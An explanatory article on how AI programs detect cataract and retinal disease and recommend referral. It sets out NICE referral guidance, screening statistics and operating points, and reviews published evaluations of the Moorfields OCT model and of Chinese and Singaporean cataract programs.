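# AI recommendations in medical diagnosis and treatment, and why clinicians keep the decision

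## What is decided when a patient is referred for cataract surgery

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) means computer programs that use information about a patient, such as a photograph of the eye or a written case history, to produce a diagnosis, a forecast or a proposed course of action. Some programs analyze one kind of image to answer one question. Others are large language models, which developers train on text, and often on images, to answer questions in ordinary language. A recommendation is a program's proposal for what should be done for a patient. In most settings a clinician still makes the decision, which commits the patient and clinic to a course of action and for which someone is answerable.

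Cataract is common, an examiner can usually see it, and surgery usually works. Even so, the decision to refer a patient for surgery depends only partly on the state of the lens.

### The disease and the path to surgery

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) defines a cataract as any opacity in the lens of the eye. NICE writes clinical guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) in England and published its cataract guideline, NG77, in 2017. The lens sits behind the pupil and focuses light on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so a cloudy lens blurs sight and causes glare, halos around lights and trouble seeing in the dark. Most cataracts come with age and get worse at a pace that is hard to predict. New glasses can help for a while, but after that the remedy is surgery to replace the clouded lens with an artificial one.

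Cataract surgery is the most common operation in the NHS. According to *Public service and private profit* (2026), a study of cataract surgery in England, the NHS paid for about 650,000 of these operations in 2023/24, up from almost 417,000 five years earlier. The World Health Organization (WHO) stated in February 2026 that nearly half of all people who need the operation cannot get it, and that in Africa about three in four go untreated, according to *Καταρράκτης*, a Greek news report from Newsbeast.

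Diagnosis rests on the patient's account and a few tests. Visual acuity is the sharpness of sight, measured on a letter chart. Someone with 6/12 vision has to stand at 6 metres to read what a person with normal sight reads at 12, and 6/18 is worse. Corrected acuity is measured with the right spectacles on, because spectacles can correct a focusing error but not a cloudy lens. The examiner uses a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, to see where the lens is cloudy and how dense the clouding is. The examiner also looks at the retina or photographs it to check for other disease. A dense cataract blurs the photograph because it is taken through the lens.

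In England, a community optometrist usually does these tests, and the optometrist or a general practitioner then refers the patient to a hospital or a private clinic under NHS contract. Staff there examine the eye again and measure it (biometry) to choose an artificial lens of the right power. The surgeon and patient decide whether to operate only after these steps.

Where eye specialists are scarce, the route to referral starts with a community health worker. Blaikie and Puri (2026), in *Screening for cataract in the community*, describe how such a worker can screen with a letter chart, a pinhole card and a torch. The worker first asks about the sight loss. Age-related cataract causes gradual, painless sight loss, so anyone with sudden loss or pain needs an eye specialist urgently. The worker then tests acuity in each eye, first unaided and then through the pinhole, which corrects much of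 any focusing error. A patient who sees better through the pinhole may need spectacles. Finally, the worker looks for a scar on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, because a scar can be mistaken for a cataract.

The last two checks need a dark room. A healthy pupil constricts briskly in torchlight even when the eye has a significant cataract, so a pupil that does not respond suggests disease of the optic nerve or retina. The worker also compares the fundal reflex in the two eyes. This is the glow reflected through the pupil from the back of the eye, and a cataract dulls it. If the eye with the duller glow also has the worse acuity, cataract is the most likely cause of the sight loss.

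A specialist doesn't have to be in the room for all of this. *Development and validation of a user-friendly smartphone imaging and telemedicine platform*, a preprint, describes a trial at 19 rural eye camps in South India. Health workers with three hours of training photographed the eyes of 1,093 patients, and ophthalmologists (eye doctors) elsewhere judged the images and clinical data. The remote ophthalmologists agreed with those at the camps on whether to refer in 96.1% of cases, and on whether the patient had any cataract in 89%. Agreement on referral can be higher because two doctors can differ over the diagnosis and still agree on whether to refer the patient. Humans read all the images in this trial. The photographs were less useful for problems outside the lens, as Digital Trends reported in *Your Android phone could become a powerful tool for detecting cataracts*, and some of the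 examinations at the camps had the advantage of drops that widen the pupil.

### What the referral turns on

NICE tells clinicians to base the referral on a discussion with the patient. The discussion covers how the cataract affects the person's vision and quality of life, whether one or both eyes have a cataract, what surgery involves, its risks and benefits, how not having surgery may affect their life, and whether they want the operation. NICE separately recommends: "Do not restrict access to cataract surgery on the basis of visual acuity." Its *May 2025 surveillance of cataracts in adults* (2025) re-examined the evidence behind the guideline on five topics related to lenses and surgical technique, but did not cover referral.

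Blaikie and Puri advise referral when vision is worse than 6/12 or 6/18, depending on local rules, and the loss fits age-related cataract and makes daily life difficult. The health worker must also see an opacity or an abnormal reflex and find no other obvious cause. The 6/12 figure is inferred from a WHO measure of how many people see better than 6/12 after their operation. Many countries offer surgery only when vision is worse than 6/18.

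A hypothetical 74-year-old woman has a cloudy right lens, reads 6/12 with her glasses on and has given up driving at night because of the glare. She does not qualify for surgery under either cut-off, since her vision is not worse than 6/12. Under the NICE rule, with the same eye findings, she may well have surgery. The cut-off makes sense where surgeons are few and the journey to hospital is long and costly, because it reserves places for people who have lost more sight. However, it misses people like her who are troubled by glare. Posterior subcapsular cataract, which forms at the back of the lens, can cause severe glare while the eye looks fairly normal from the front.

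The phrase "visually significant cataract", common in research on AI, means clouding of the lens that reduces corrected vision below a stated level. Even a program that detected it perfectly would show only whether a patient's cataract meets that cut-off, which NICE forbids clinicians to treat as decisive.

Other eye disease can change the answer. A patient with a cataract may also be losing sight to glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve in a way that lens surgery cannot repair. A screening service can detect the cataract but miss the glaucoma. *Tele-optometry for eye disease screening*, a 2026 review, lists a telemedicine service in rural South India that detected over 90% of cataract cases but only 12.5% of glaucoma cases, though it includes a note that readers should verify the values for each condition. If the figures are roughly right, many patients there could have had a correct cataract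 diagnosis but a wrong idea of why they could not see.

The referrer discusses the risks of surgery in general terms. NICE advises staff at the surgical service to then consider using a validated formula to estimate the patient's own risk of complications. Staff should explain the result and discuss how it affects what the patient wants to do.

### Capacity

Whether and when the patient has the operation also depends on funding and available surgical places. Funders' rules have long been able to override clinical ones. In Optician's *NICE cataract referrals*, a trade article from before 2022, a clinician who sorted referrals described local funders refusing patients who didn't meet visual acuity thresholds, despite NICE guideline NG77. The clinician still advised colleagues to follow the funder's criteria, because the funder pays for the surgery.

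In 2026, some integrated care boards, the bodies that plan and pay for local health services in England, control when patients are treated by setting minimum waits. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, asked all 36 boards whether they do this. Of the 35 that replied, 17 did, with minimums of between 12 and 16 weeks, according to BMJ Group's *The BMJ reveals minimum waits of up to 16 weeks*. For cataract treatment, the minimum is 16 weeks in South East London and 14 weeks in Thames Valley. Jim Mackey, the head of NHS England, had said that a provider might be able to do a cataract in four days, and the board could tell it to take ten weeks, the newspaper Morning Star reported. Boards write the waits into contracts. NHS Greater Manchester's *FOI2026/1819* (2026), for example, sets out a 12-week minimum for private providers that work across several specialties, with an exemption for urgent cases.

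In *Surgery*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Karin Smyth (2026) defended these powers as a way for boards to live within their budgets and said that NHS England had worked with them to keep planned waits within the 18-week national standard. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told *The BMJ* that a minimum wait can be a fair and rational way to spread a budget, but worried that nobody has made clear how to do it fairly. The Royal College of Surgeons objected that minimum waits deliberately delay patients who are ready for treatment and who may get worse meanwhile. Both points can be true. It is hard to say how much the waits harm cataract patients, because the health department does not count the cataract operations that boards delayed for lack of money, as Smyth (2026) told Parliament in *Cataracts*.

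Two patients with identical eyes who live on opposite sides of a board's boundary can wait very different times for the same operation. A photograph of the lens gives an AI system no information about this difference.

### Detecting, predicting, recommending, deciding

People often run together four acts in this pathway, in medicine generally as much as in eye care.

Detecting a disease means stating what is present now, such as that the woman's right lens is cloudy. A second examiner can check this the same afternoon. A prediction states how likely a future outcome is, such as her reading better than 6/12 after surgery or having a complication. It can be checked only after the operation, and for patients who never have surgery, no one can find out how it would have gone.

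A recommendation also requires a view about which outcomes are worth which risks. A cloudy lens and a good forecast lead to "refer" only when someone adds a rule. The rule might be that vision below 6/18 deserves surgery, or it might be a treatment threshold, which is the probability of benefit above which treatment is worth its harms for a given patient. Even a sensible rule is somebody's policy, and if the policy changes from 6/18 to 6/12, a program built on the old one starts giving wrong recommendations for the same eyes.

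A decision differs in kind from a recommendation because it binds people, and cataract surgery involves several decisions. When the optometrist refers the patient and she agrees to go, they commit her and the clinic only to an assessment. The surgeon later decides whether to offer the operation, and the patient decides whether to have it. The board has already decided how soon the clinic may perform it. A program that prints "refer for surgery" has made none of these decisions, unless the clinic has arranged for its output to take effect automatically.

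That arrangement distinguishes assistive systems from autonomous ones. A clinician must consider an assistive system's output before anyone acts on it, whereas staff or patients act on an autonomous system's output without a clinician reviewing that case, as already happens with a few devices for diabetic eye disease. The same software can be either, or even both in one clinic. If an ophthalmologist reviews every patient the program flags and the rest go home without review, the program is assistive for the flagged patients and autonomous for the others.

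### Scoring a system's answers

To test a system, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, which comes from expert judgment or later outcomes. In a hypothetical example, 100 people come to a screening camp, and a program reads a photograph of each person. A panel of ophthalmologists finds visually significant cataract in 20 of them.

| | Cataract, by the panel | No cataract, by the panel | Total |
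|---|---|---|---|
| Program: "refer" | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Program: "do not refer" | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, 72 of 80, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 18 of 26, or 69%.

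The positive predictive value depends heavily on who comes to the camp. If the same program screens a younger population in which 20 people in 1,000 have the condition, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it still flags 18 of the 20 but also flags 98 of the other 980. The positive predictive value drops to 18 in 116, or about 16%, so about five out of six people who travel to the hospital on the program's advice have no visually significant cataract.

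Most programs of this kind give each photograph a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the output reads "refer". With a lower operating point, the program in the example might flag 19 of the 20 people with the condition and 16 of the 80 without it. Sensitivity would rise to 95%, specificity would fall to 80%, and only 19 of the 35 people flagged would have the condition. Whether finding one more patient justifies eight more wasted journeys is again a question of policy, and the answer may depend on how far patients have to travel to the clinic.

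The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the program scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The camp yields 20 times 80, or 1,600, such pairs; if the person with cataract has the higher score in 1,520 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC does not depend on any one operating point, a high value does not show whether the clinic has chosen a sensible one.

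Published results measure how well a program detects disease. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) reported a sensitivity of 99.3%, a specificity of 95.7% and an AUROC of 0.99 for a program that checks photographs from a smartphone camera for retinal disease. The reference standard was grading by specialist ophthalmologists who did not see the program's answers. To assess a program on referral for cataract surgery as NICE intends it, the graders would also have to know how the cataract affected each patient's life and whether the patient wanted the operation.

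## How an image-reading system produces a referral recommendation

A program that reads images learns to give the kind of label its developers' examples have. If ophthalmologists label each photograph with the density of the cataract, the program grades only density.

To build such a program, developers collect images, have experts label them, train a network on them, turn its output into a score, choose a cut-off and decide what action follows each result. Many of these choices are technical, but the labels, the cut-off and the rules for action also determine how much weight a missed cataract is given compared with a wasted journey.

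### From photographs to an instruction

Developers first choose what kind of image to use. A slit-lamp photograph shows the lens directly, but taking one requires a slit lamp and someone who can use it. A photograph of the retina shows a cataract only indirectly, as blur, but many services already take them to screen for diabetic eye disease. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* describes a program from Singapore that used more than 25,000 retinal photographs.

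Developers also choose which images to leave out. Excluding blurred images makes the labels more reliable, and a clinic would often retake a bad image anyway. However, a program trained only on clear images may give poor answers on the blurred ones that a busy clinic keeps. Developers may also leave out rare diseases because a network can learn little from a handful of examples, but the program then cannot name the disease when a patient has it.

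A poor set of training images often goes unnoticed until the program is used in another clinic. Jeffry Hogg, a researcher at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, told The Ophthalmologist that a model trained on one type of imaging device may be less accurate on another, because it picks up subtle differences between the devices' images. Buyers may struggle to check for this in advance. A review of 36 eye-care AI tools approved in Europe, Australia and the US found a lack of transparency about training data, according to OT's *Review highlights shortcomings of AI tools approved by regulatory bodies* (2025).

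The next choice is who labels the images, and on what evidence. Using one expert is cheap, but any mistake goes into the training data. Having two experts label the images separately, with a third to settle disagreements, catches many mistakes but costs two or three times as much. A later outcome, such as the diagnosis in the patient's notes a year on, is usually better evidence than an expert's opinion of the image, but someone has to trace it for every patient.

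*AI-based diagnosis of nuclear cataract from slit-lamp videos* describes a program that uses the WHO's three-stage grading scale. Graders agree very well on this scale and less well on finer ones, but with such coarse grades, nobody can later set a cut-off that falls inside a stage.

A label can also reflect a referral policy. Unlike "dense cataract", which describes the lens, "refer" describes what a particular grader would do. A network trained on labels from graders used to a 6/18 rule therefore applies something like that rule, although nobody wrote it into the program.

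A neural network is a long chain of calculations, typically with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software passes a labelled photograph through the chain, which yields a probability for each possible label. The software then computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer was, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A common loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "refer", a probability of 0.7 for "refer" gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The software repeats this process many times over thousands of images.

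A network trained for long enough can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some patients' images out of training, using a validation set to choose settings and a test set to measure accuracy at the end. A large gap between training and test accuracy means the network has fitted peculiarities of its training images. If images of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets, the gap can disappear, making the program look more accurate than it is.

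The trained network's probability for "refer" serves as the score, and developers then choose the operating point. One common method is to pick the one with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity, which implicitly weights missed patients against needless referrals. In the screening camp described earlier, 20 people had visually significant cataract and 80 did not. Missing one more patient there lowers sensitivity by 5 percentage points, while one more needless referral lowers specificity by 1.25 points, so one missed patient counts as much as four needless referrals. In the younger population, with 20 cases among 1,000 people, one missed patient counts as much as 49. Nobody chose these ratios, which come from the number of people with and without cataract and don't reflect the harm of a missed cataract or a wasted journey.

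Developers can instead ask clinicians or patients how bad each kind of mistake is, and pick the operating point with the least total harm. People will give different answers, but others can at least see them. A clinic soon notices if the operating point is too low, because it fills up with people who don't need surgery, but it may not find out that the point is too high until patients whom the program cleared come back with worse sight.

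Finally, somebody assigns an action to each result. "Refer" might mean sending a letter straight to the hospital or putting the photograph in a queue for an ophthalmologist. "Do not refer" might mean another photograph in a year, or nothing. The action has to fit local services, because a clinic with one waiting list gains little from having patients sorted accurately into four levels of urgency.

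### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best-known designs, a program that Moorfields Eye Hospital built with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The program reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. It recommends one of four options that Moorfields already used: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

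The program uses two networks. The first produces a tissue map by assigning every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. The second takes this map, rather than the raw scan, and gives a probability for each of the four recommendations and for ten further diagnoses.

The two networks needed different training data. For the first, ophthalmologists outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans. They outlined about three of the 128 slices in each, which was about as much work as outlining 21 full scans. The second network needed far more patients but less work on each. It used 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. The labels came from a search of clinical notes, a review of the scans by ophthalmologists and optometrists and, for some diseases, treatment records.

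Some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to experts, so De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of each network and averaged the 25 results. The five tissue maps agree where the image is clear, so a clinician can find the doubtful areas by looking for places where the maps differ.

The team tested the program on 997 other patients. The reference standard came from each patient's records, including what clinicians had learned after the first visit. Four retina specialists and four optometrists at Moorfields gave recommendations for the same patients, first from the OCT scan alone and later from the scan, a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes.

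Using only the scan, the program was wrong for 5.5% of patients and the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two specialists and all four optometrists did significantly worse than the program. When the experts also had the photograph and notes, five of the eight came close to the program's accuracy and three still did significantly worse. The program never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral.

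The test conditions favored the program because the patients came from the hospital that had supplied the training scans, and the team had excluded unreadable scans and conditions with fewer than ten cases. The task was still hard, since the eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of cases even when they had all the information.

The split between two networks helps when a hospital buys a different scanner. Another manufacturer's machine makes the same tissue look different, but the disease and its urgency stay the same. When De Fauw and colleagues gave the program scans from a second manufacturer, it was wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients, because the first network labelled parts of the unfamiliar images as extra layers of retina. Ophthalmologists then outlined tissues in 152 scans from the new machine, and the team retrained only the first network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four patients.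 Because the second network needed no retraining, the team didn't have to find thousands more patients with a known diagnosis. On a third make of scanner, for which the team had only six outlined scans, retraining reduced the error rate less, from 16.4% to 9.8%.

On the original scanner, the split made no difference to accuracy. A single network trained to go straight from scan to recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of patients, the same as the split system. The tissue map makes the program easier to move to a new scanner, and a clinician can check the map before accepting the recommendation.

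Clinicians' values enter this design twice. First, a table assigns each diagnosis a level of urgency, following practice at Moorfields, and the most urgent diagnosis on the scan determines the recommendation. Second, the team's clinical experts gave penalty points to each kind of mistake, and the team adjusted the four probabilities to lower the total penalty. Suppose a scan gets 0.6 for "routine" and 0.4 for "urgent". Without adjustment, the program recommends routine referral. If the developers double the weight on "urgent", that score rises to 0.8 and the program recommends urgent referral for the same scan. The right multiplier depends on how much worse it is to delay an urgent patient than to hurry a routine one, which the clinicians decided on the patients' behalf.

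### What happened to the Moorfields model

Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) summarized the result as 94% accuracy in referral decisions for over 50 eye diseases. It added that the system needed clinical trials and regulatory approval before any use in clinics, and DeepMind gave the same warning. In 2019 Moorfields transferred its agreements to Google Health. According to IE CGC's *Case Study 2 DeepMind*, DeepMind demonstrated a prototype device that year and hoped to get it approved.

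In a harder test, the HERMES study, researchers tried the model with community optometrists in the UK. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model could process images from only 204 of 396 participants. A fuller account, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), reports that the model supported scanners from only two manufacturers, and that 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format. The two-network design means less work to add a scanner, but each one must still be added separately.

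The model had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 20% among participants whose scans it could process. It therefore recommended referral for four out of five people who did not need one by the reference standard. The specificity estimate is rough because it rests on few participants (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%), but even 37% would be poor. For urgent referrals alone, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 90%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the model did worse than hospital specialists reviewing cases remotely and about as well as the optometrists.

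Much of the over-referral seems to come from the model's preset referral rules. In an analysis added after the main results, Sharma and colleagues compared the model with a second reference standard that applied those same rules. By that standard, every referral it recommended was needed. The human assessors had also considered the patient's history and preferences, which an OCT scan does not contain. A clinician may know that a finding is old and that the patient does not want treatment, but under a fixed rule everyone with that finding is referred. The model also misread some scans. Even by the rule-based standard, its sensitivity for the correct diagnosis was only 83%.

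Insight's *AI OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial* reported that a different OCT program, for swelling of the retina in diabetes, substantially cut needless referrals in a randomized trial. So we can't assume that every OCT program refers too many people.

### From home to the cataract hospital

Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Universal artificial intelligence platform for collaborative management of cataracts*, built a program for cataract and placed it inside a referral scheme. Their group in China had earlier built a program for childhood cataract and wanted one that could handle patients of any age, before or after surgery. They used 37,638 slit-lamp photographs of 10,257 people from a national screening project, with 30,132 of the photographs used for training. Two experienced ophthalmologists labelled each photograph separately and consulted a third if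 they disagreed.

The program first identifies the type of photograph, because otherwise it could mistake a difference in lighting for a difference in the lens. There are four types, since the pupil may or may not be dilated with drops and the light may be broad or a narrow slit. Broad light shows the whole area of clouding, while a slit beam is better for grading the nucleus, the center of the lens. Hospitals routinely dilate the pupil, but most community screening programs prefer not to because of the time, the cost and the risk of complications.

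Next, the program classifies the eye as having a normal lens, a cataract or a lens already operated on. It then recommends referral or follow-up. For an adult, it recommends referral if there is a nuclear cataract of grade III or higher. When the nucleus is clearer, it still recommends referral if it finds significant clouding just under the front or back surface of the lens. For a child, it looks for clouding in the central 3 mm, in the line of sight, because a cataract there can interfere with the development of vision.

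The second check on adults could help the 74-year-old woman who gave up driving at night, if her cataract forms at the back of the lens and causes glare. With a mild nuclear cataract and the same glare, she would get "follow-up", because the referral rule uses her age and the photograph but not her acuity or her daily life. Wu and colleagues did not set a cut-off for referral and took the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, this amounts to a cut-off of 0.5, so the program refers an eye only if it is more likely than not to need referral. This cut-off is also a judgement, though one that is easier to overlook, and a service more worried about missing patients would set it lower.

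The program was accurate on stored photographs, with an AUROC of about 0.99 for the type of photograph and the state of the eye, and above 0.91 for every kind of referral. *Application of artificial intelligence in cataract management* reports that an earlier program, from 2015, reached only 70.7% agreement on which cataracts needed referral.

The referral scheme has three levels. At home, people enter their visual acuity and a short history on a phone, and those who report blurred or worsening sight go to a community health center. Staff there photograph the eye with a slit lamp and upload the picture. If the program recommends referral, a doctor gets an immediate notification and confirms the referral before the patient goes for a full examination. Doctors also review all cases every week, so if someone is wrongly cleared and goes home, a doctor should find the mistake within days.

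Wu and colleagues ran a pilot in the Yuexiu district of Guangzhou in the first half of 2018, at four health centers that had never offered eye care. The pilot covered 61,210 residents, of whom 3,600 had an eye examination. After both the program and ophthalmologists had checked the results, 1,090 of those examined went on to an eye clinic. The program was less accurate in the pilot than on stored photographs. For cataract severity, with an undilated pupil and a slit beam, the AUROC was 0.98 on the stored photographs and 0.92 in the health centers. Picture quality need not be a barrier in such places, since 98.7% of the slit-lamp images in a later community study by Wu, Liu and colleagues were of acceptable quality.

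The pilot's best-known figure, that one ophthalmologist could serve 10.2 times as many people as under the usual system, comes from an uneven comparison. The team counted all 61,210 residents as served by three ophthalmologists in half a year, or about 40,800 per doctor per year, and compared this with 4,000 outpatients per doctor at a specialist hospital. The outpatients had all come to a clinic, but most of the residents had at most filled in a form on a phone. If we count only the 3,600 people who were examined, each doctor served 2,400 a year. The scheme brought eye examinations to places that had none, and it may save specialists' time, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

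### Written rules for very short-sighted patients

Severe short-sightedness, or high myopia, makes the choice of operation harder. The eye is abnormally long and the retina is often damaged, so a new lens may not restore sight, and some patients need retinal surgery as well or instead.

*Artificial intelligence applications facilitate decision-making in cataract surgery for highly myopic patients* (Su, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai that combines two existing models with a set of written rules. One model grades the cataract from slit-lamp photographs, and the other predicts vision after cataract surgery from an OCT scan. The rules then check, in up to five successive steps, the patient's current acuity, the predicted improvement, the cataract grade, the OCT scan and the length of the eye. They lead to one of four recommendations: no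 surgery, cataract surgery, retinal surgery, or both operations together.

Forecasting the benefit of surgery brings this design closer to a surgeon's reasoning than a grade alone would. A hospital that disagrees with a written rule can also change it without retraining a network. But someone has to choose the cut-offs. Su and colleagues recommended cataract surgery when the clouding of the nucleus, or of the cortex around it, was above grade 3.5. They also reported how often the program's grade came within 1.0 of the experts' grade. If the experts grade an eye 3.0 and the program grades it 3.9, that measure counts the result as a success, even though only the program's grade would lead to a recommendation for surgery.

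The team tested the model on 107 eyes from its own hospital and 55 from a hospital in Wuhan. Two ophthalmologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. All three were co-authors of the study. The team acknowledges that the field has no agreed criteria for these operations. The table gives agreement with the ophthalmologists' verdicts. "Harder cases" are eyes for which they chose anything other than cataract surgery alone.

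| Eyes | Model | Senior doctor | Junior doctor | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, all 107 | 96.3% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 86.9% |
| Shanghai, 12 harder cases | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Wuhan, all 55 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 70.9% |
| Wuhan, 17 harder cases | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

The model's score of 96.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the experts in Shanghai chose plain cataract surgery for 95 of the 107 eyes. A program that always recommended cataract surgery would have scored 88.8%, more than the resident and almost as much as the senior doctor. The harder cases are a better test of judgement. On those, the model did better than the resident and worse than both more experienced doctors, though there were few such cases.

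The model also erred toward recommending surgery on the harder cases in Wuhan. The experts advised against surgery for 15 eyes there, and the published totals imply that the model recommended cataract surgery for eight of them. Every eye in both test sets had already had a cataract operation, because Su and colleagues needed to check the forecasts against acuity measured four weeks after surgery. The test therefore excluded people whom surgeons had turned away or who had declined surgery, so it provides little evidence of how the rules would work for them.

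The forecasts of vision were also uncertain. In Wuhan, where the hospital used different OCT scanners, they were off by an average of 0.31 on the logarithmic acuity scale, about the difference between 6/6 and 6/12. In Shanghai the average error was half as large, but of the 20 eyes that saw 6/12 or worse after surgery, the model had predicted this for only 11. The other nine patients would have gone into surgery with too hopeful a forecast.

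Even with better forecasts, someone would still have to decide how much improvement justifies the risk of an operation. A rule that requires a minimum gain in acuity applies the same threshold to a driver about to lose a licence and to someone who would rather put up with blurred sight than have another operation.

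## Testing an image-reading system, from stored pictures to working clinics

A claim that a program matches experts usually begins with a reader study, in which the program and a group of clinicians judge the same stored images. Researchers can then test the program on images from other populations, run it during normal care without showing clinicians its results, and compare patients with and without it in a randomized trial. After that, someone still has to monitor how it performs in everyday clinical use. The later tests cost more, and most cataract programs have not undergone them.

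Tham, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting visually significant cataract using retinal photograph-based deep learning*, ran the first two of these tests on the Singapore program that checks photographs of the retina for the haze of a cloudy lens. A network reduces each photograph to 2,048 numbers, and a second model turns those into a probability that the eye has a visually significant cataract. Tham and colleagues counted a cataract as visually significant if the clouding reached a set grade and corrected vision was worse than 6/18.

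### Six human readers and 186 eyes

For the reader study, Tham and colleagues picked 186 eyes, 89 of which had a visually significant cataract. The human readers were four ophthalmologists with one to seven years' experience and two professional graders, whose job is to assess eye photographs. All six first judged the retinal photographs alone. The ophthalmologists then judged the eyes again using both the retinal photographs and a slit-lamp photograph of each lens.

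| Reader | Found, of 89 | False alarms, of 97 | Found with slit-lamp photograph | False alarms with slit-lamp photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 83 | 1 | – | – |
| Ophthalmologist 1 | 83 | 7 | 86 | 9 |
| Ophthalmologist 2 | 48 | 2 | 53 | 2 |
| Ophthalmologist 3 | 54 | 3 | 71 | 6 |
| Ophthalmologist 4 | 26 | 1 | 46 | 3 |
| Grader 1 | 24 | 0 | – | – |
| Grader 2 | 22 | 0 | – | – |

The program made 7 mistakes in all. The first ophthalmologist made 13, or 12 with the slit-lamp photographs, but chance could explain the difference between the ophthalmologist and the program. The other five people made significantly more mistakes than the program.

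The program did well, but the task was an unusual one for a doctor. The reference standard included each person's measured vision, which the readers didn't have, so they had to infer it from a photograph. The program had trained on thousands of photographs whose labels depended on that measurement. In a clinic, an ophthalmologist would have the measurement in the patient's notes and could examine the eye. The study therefore shows that the program was better than most of these readers at inferring significant cataract from a photograph, but not that it is better at choosing whom to refer.

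The two graders' caution may also explain part of the gap. They raised no false alarms and missed about three-quarters of the cataracts, which suggests that they called an eye positive only when the haze was unmistakable. If Tham and colleagues had told them to flag anything doubtful, they would probably have found more cataracts and raised more false alarms. When readers give only yes-or-no answers, it is hard to tell whether they differ in skill or in how sure they must be before calling an eye positive.

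Almost half of the 186 eyes in the reader study had a visually significant cataract. This mix is justified because a random sample of that size from the same populations would have included only about five such eyes, too few to measure sensitivity. But it makes the program's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Of the 84 eyes that the program flagged, 83 had a visually significant cataract, a positive predictive value of 99%. That figure would be much lower in any screening service, because far fewer of the eyes screened would have one.

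### The same program in whole populations

Tham and colleagues also ran the program on much larger sets of photographs from population studies, which had invited residents of an area for an eye examination whether or not they had symptoms. The internal test set came from the same study of Malay residents of Singapore as the training images, but included different people. The three external sets came from studies of Indian and Chinese residents of Singapore and of residents of Beijing.

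The table gives the results per eye. The counts of cataracts found and false alarms in the last three rows are approximate because they are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Test set | Eyes | With significant cataract | Found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study | 186 | 89 (48%) | 83 | 1 | 99% |
| Singapore, Malay (internal) | 1,692 | 72 (4.3%) | 69 | 178 | 28% |
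| Singapore, Indian | 5,626 | 138 (2.5%) | 130 | 532 | 20% |
| Singapore, Chinese | 5,747 | 141 (2.5%) | 135 | 667 | 17% |
| Beijing | 4,632 | 48 (1.0%) | 43 | 866 | 5% |

In the three Singapore populations, the AUROC stayed between 0.963 and 0.966, while the positive predictive value ranged from 17% to 28%. In Beijing, about 19 of every 20 alarms were false, despite an AUROC of 0.916.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds. In the internal set, 72 eyes had the condition and 1,620 did not, so before the test the odds that an eye had it were 1 to 22.5. An alarm multiplies those odds by

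sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.958 ÷ 0.110, or about 8.7. After an alarm the odds are 8.7 to 22.5, or about 1 to 2.6, the same ratio as 69 correct alarms to 178 false ones.

In Beijing the odds before the test were much lower, at 1 to 95.5. If an alarm had still multiplied them by 8.7, the positive predictive value would have been about 8%, so most of the fall from 28% comes from the rarity of the condition. The rest comes from the program doing worse on these photographs, where its sensitivity dropped to 88.8% and its specificity to 81.1%. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds by only 4.7, and the predictive value was near 5%.

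The reason the program did worse there is less clear. Tham and colleagues point out that the Beijing study used a different cataract grading system and a different grader, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements about grading. The estimate of sensitivity is rough because only 48 eyes were affected. The estimate of specificity is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval of 70.5% to 88.2% corresponds to between about 540 and 1,350 false alarms, a difference large enough to matter to a clinic planning its appointments.

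The false-alarm rate in the reader study is harder to explain. The 97 eyes without significant cataract were chosen at random from the Indian and Chinese sets, where the program raised a false alarm in roughly one eye in ten. About ten false alarms would therefore be expected, but there was only one. A higher operating point could reduce false alarms, but it should also have lowered sensitivity. At a specificity of 90%, the program's sensitivity was already down to 91.0% in the Chinese set and 94.0% in the Indian one, yet in the reader study it reached 93.3% with a specificity of 99.0%. The selected eyes were probably easier for the program than the populations they came from. The difference, which the paper's main text does not explain, makes the comparison with the ophthalmologists harder to apply to a screening service.

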